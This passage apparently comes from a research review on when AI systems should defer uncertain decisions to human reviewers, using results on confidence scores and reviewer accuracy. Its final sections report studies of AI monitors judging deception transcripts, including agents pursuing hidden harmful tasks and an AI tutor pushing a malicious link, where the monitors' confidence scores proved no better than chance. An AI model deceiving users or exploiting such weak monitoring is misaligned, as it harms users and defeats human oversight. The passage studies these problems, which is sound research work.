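Another reason to defer to people concerns their preferences, which Jain and colleagues argue are a class of cases where people are more accurate than an AI by definition. This is convincing when people are asked about their own wishes, but a hired reviewer guessing what a customer wants lacks this advantage, and an AI that has seen the customer's past choices might guess better. The argument therefore supports asking the customer but gives little support for sending the question to a general review desk.

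Help from the AI can make reviewers more accurate but may add little to the accuracy of the whole system. Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On the least confident items, this raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. About two-thirds of the improvement came from items the AI already had right, where people could not improve on its answer. On the items the AI got wrong, accuracy rose only from 19.3% to 24.6%, a gain that could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people still adopted a suggestion 61% of the time.

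In another experiment, the AI split each question into smaller ones and passed the uncertain parts to people. On the 20 least confident FACTS Search items, the majority vote was right 11 times, compared with nine for people without help and six for the AI. On GPQA, the method got only one of 12 items right, compared with six for people without help. Splitting helps when the parts can be looked up separately, but hurts when a question has to be understood as a whole.

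The last argument is that even a much less accurate reviewer can catch the AI's errors if the reviewer makes different mistakes. Suppose an AI is right 99% of the time and a reviewer 80%, with independent errors. Deferral could then raise accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points, but that would remove 80% of the AI's errors. This could matter a great deal where each error is serious. Jain and colleagues add that a team of people and AI raters may be harder to exploit, because an output that targets an AI rater's weakness may not fool a person. That protection works only if the person sees the output, so it depends on random audits of the AI's confident cases as well as on deferral.

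### Why it may fade

The better the AI gets, the more precisely its confidence score has to pick out errors. Reviewers who correct 70% of the AI's errors but change 10% of its right answers to wrong ones improve the answers they review only if more than an eighth of those answers are wrong. The table shows what this requires of the confidence score as the AI's error rate falls.

| AI's error rate | Most that these reviewers could add | How concentrated errors must be in the queue to break even |
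|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 points | 1.25 times the average |
| 1% | 0.7 points | 12.5 times |
| 0.1% | 0.07 points | 125 times |

The table assumes that reviewers stay equally good when errors become rarer. This is optimistic, because an AI that is wrong once in 1,000 cases probably fails on cases that are hard for everyone.

The remaining errors may also be the hardest to find with confidence scores. If consistent errors keep growing as a share of the total, as Tan, Sun and colleagues' results suggest, more of the errors will have high confidence, and people will receive cases that the AI would usually have got right.

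Eventually the AI could be more accurate than people on every group of cases anyone can identify in advance. Any rule for deferring to people would then lower accuracy, even if people were still right on some scattered cases where the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues' data do not show that this has happened. On the items where GPT-5-mini was least confident, people's majority vote beat it in four of the eight sets, but only by one to three items, and GPT-5-mini is a small model. Jain and colleagues themselves describe as the default trajectory a future in which AI alone consistently beats any human–AI team.

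To measure whether reviewers improve on the AI, an organisation also needs correct answers from someone more reliable than both. Jain and colleagues expect these answers to become harder to collect as AI approaches expert level. Without them, an organisation could unknowingly keep a review desk that lowers accuracy or close one that raises it.

### Honest error and deliberate misbehaviour

Calibration helps with honest errors, where a system tries to give the right answer and fails, but a system that misbehaves deliberately has no reason to flag its misbehavior. Shah and colleagues think an AI's mistakes are much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, works well against mistakes. If they are right, a model's own confidence is most useful for the more common and less severe failures.

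Xu and colleagues' three deception datasets come close to testing whether a separate AI judge could catch deliberate misbehaviour and defer the cases it is unsure about. GPT-5-mini read 306 transcripts and judged whether another AI's behaviour was suspicious. It was right 76.8% of the time, but none of the 39 confidence scores tested separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones. The highest AUROC was 0.523, barely above chance. The scores failed to do this even though the judge's mistakes were unintentional.

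The test may make the judge look worse than it was. In SHADE-Arena, which the researchers name as the main source of the failure, they counted a transcript as innocent if the agent finished its ordinary task but not the harmful one. A judge could therefore be marked wrong for confidently calling an agent suspicious when it had tried to do harm and failed. The researchers also removed the agents' private reasoning because it made deception too easy to detect, so a judge that could read it might do better.

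Splitting the task into parts did not solve the problem either. In one Hidden Agenda conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The AI that divided up the work turned the conversation into ten questions about gardening, none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. This method produced the wrong final verdict on all 17 of the least confident deception items, although people without help had been right on nine.
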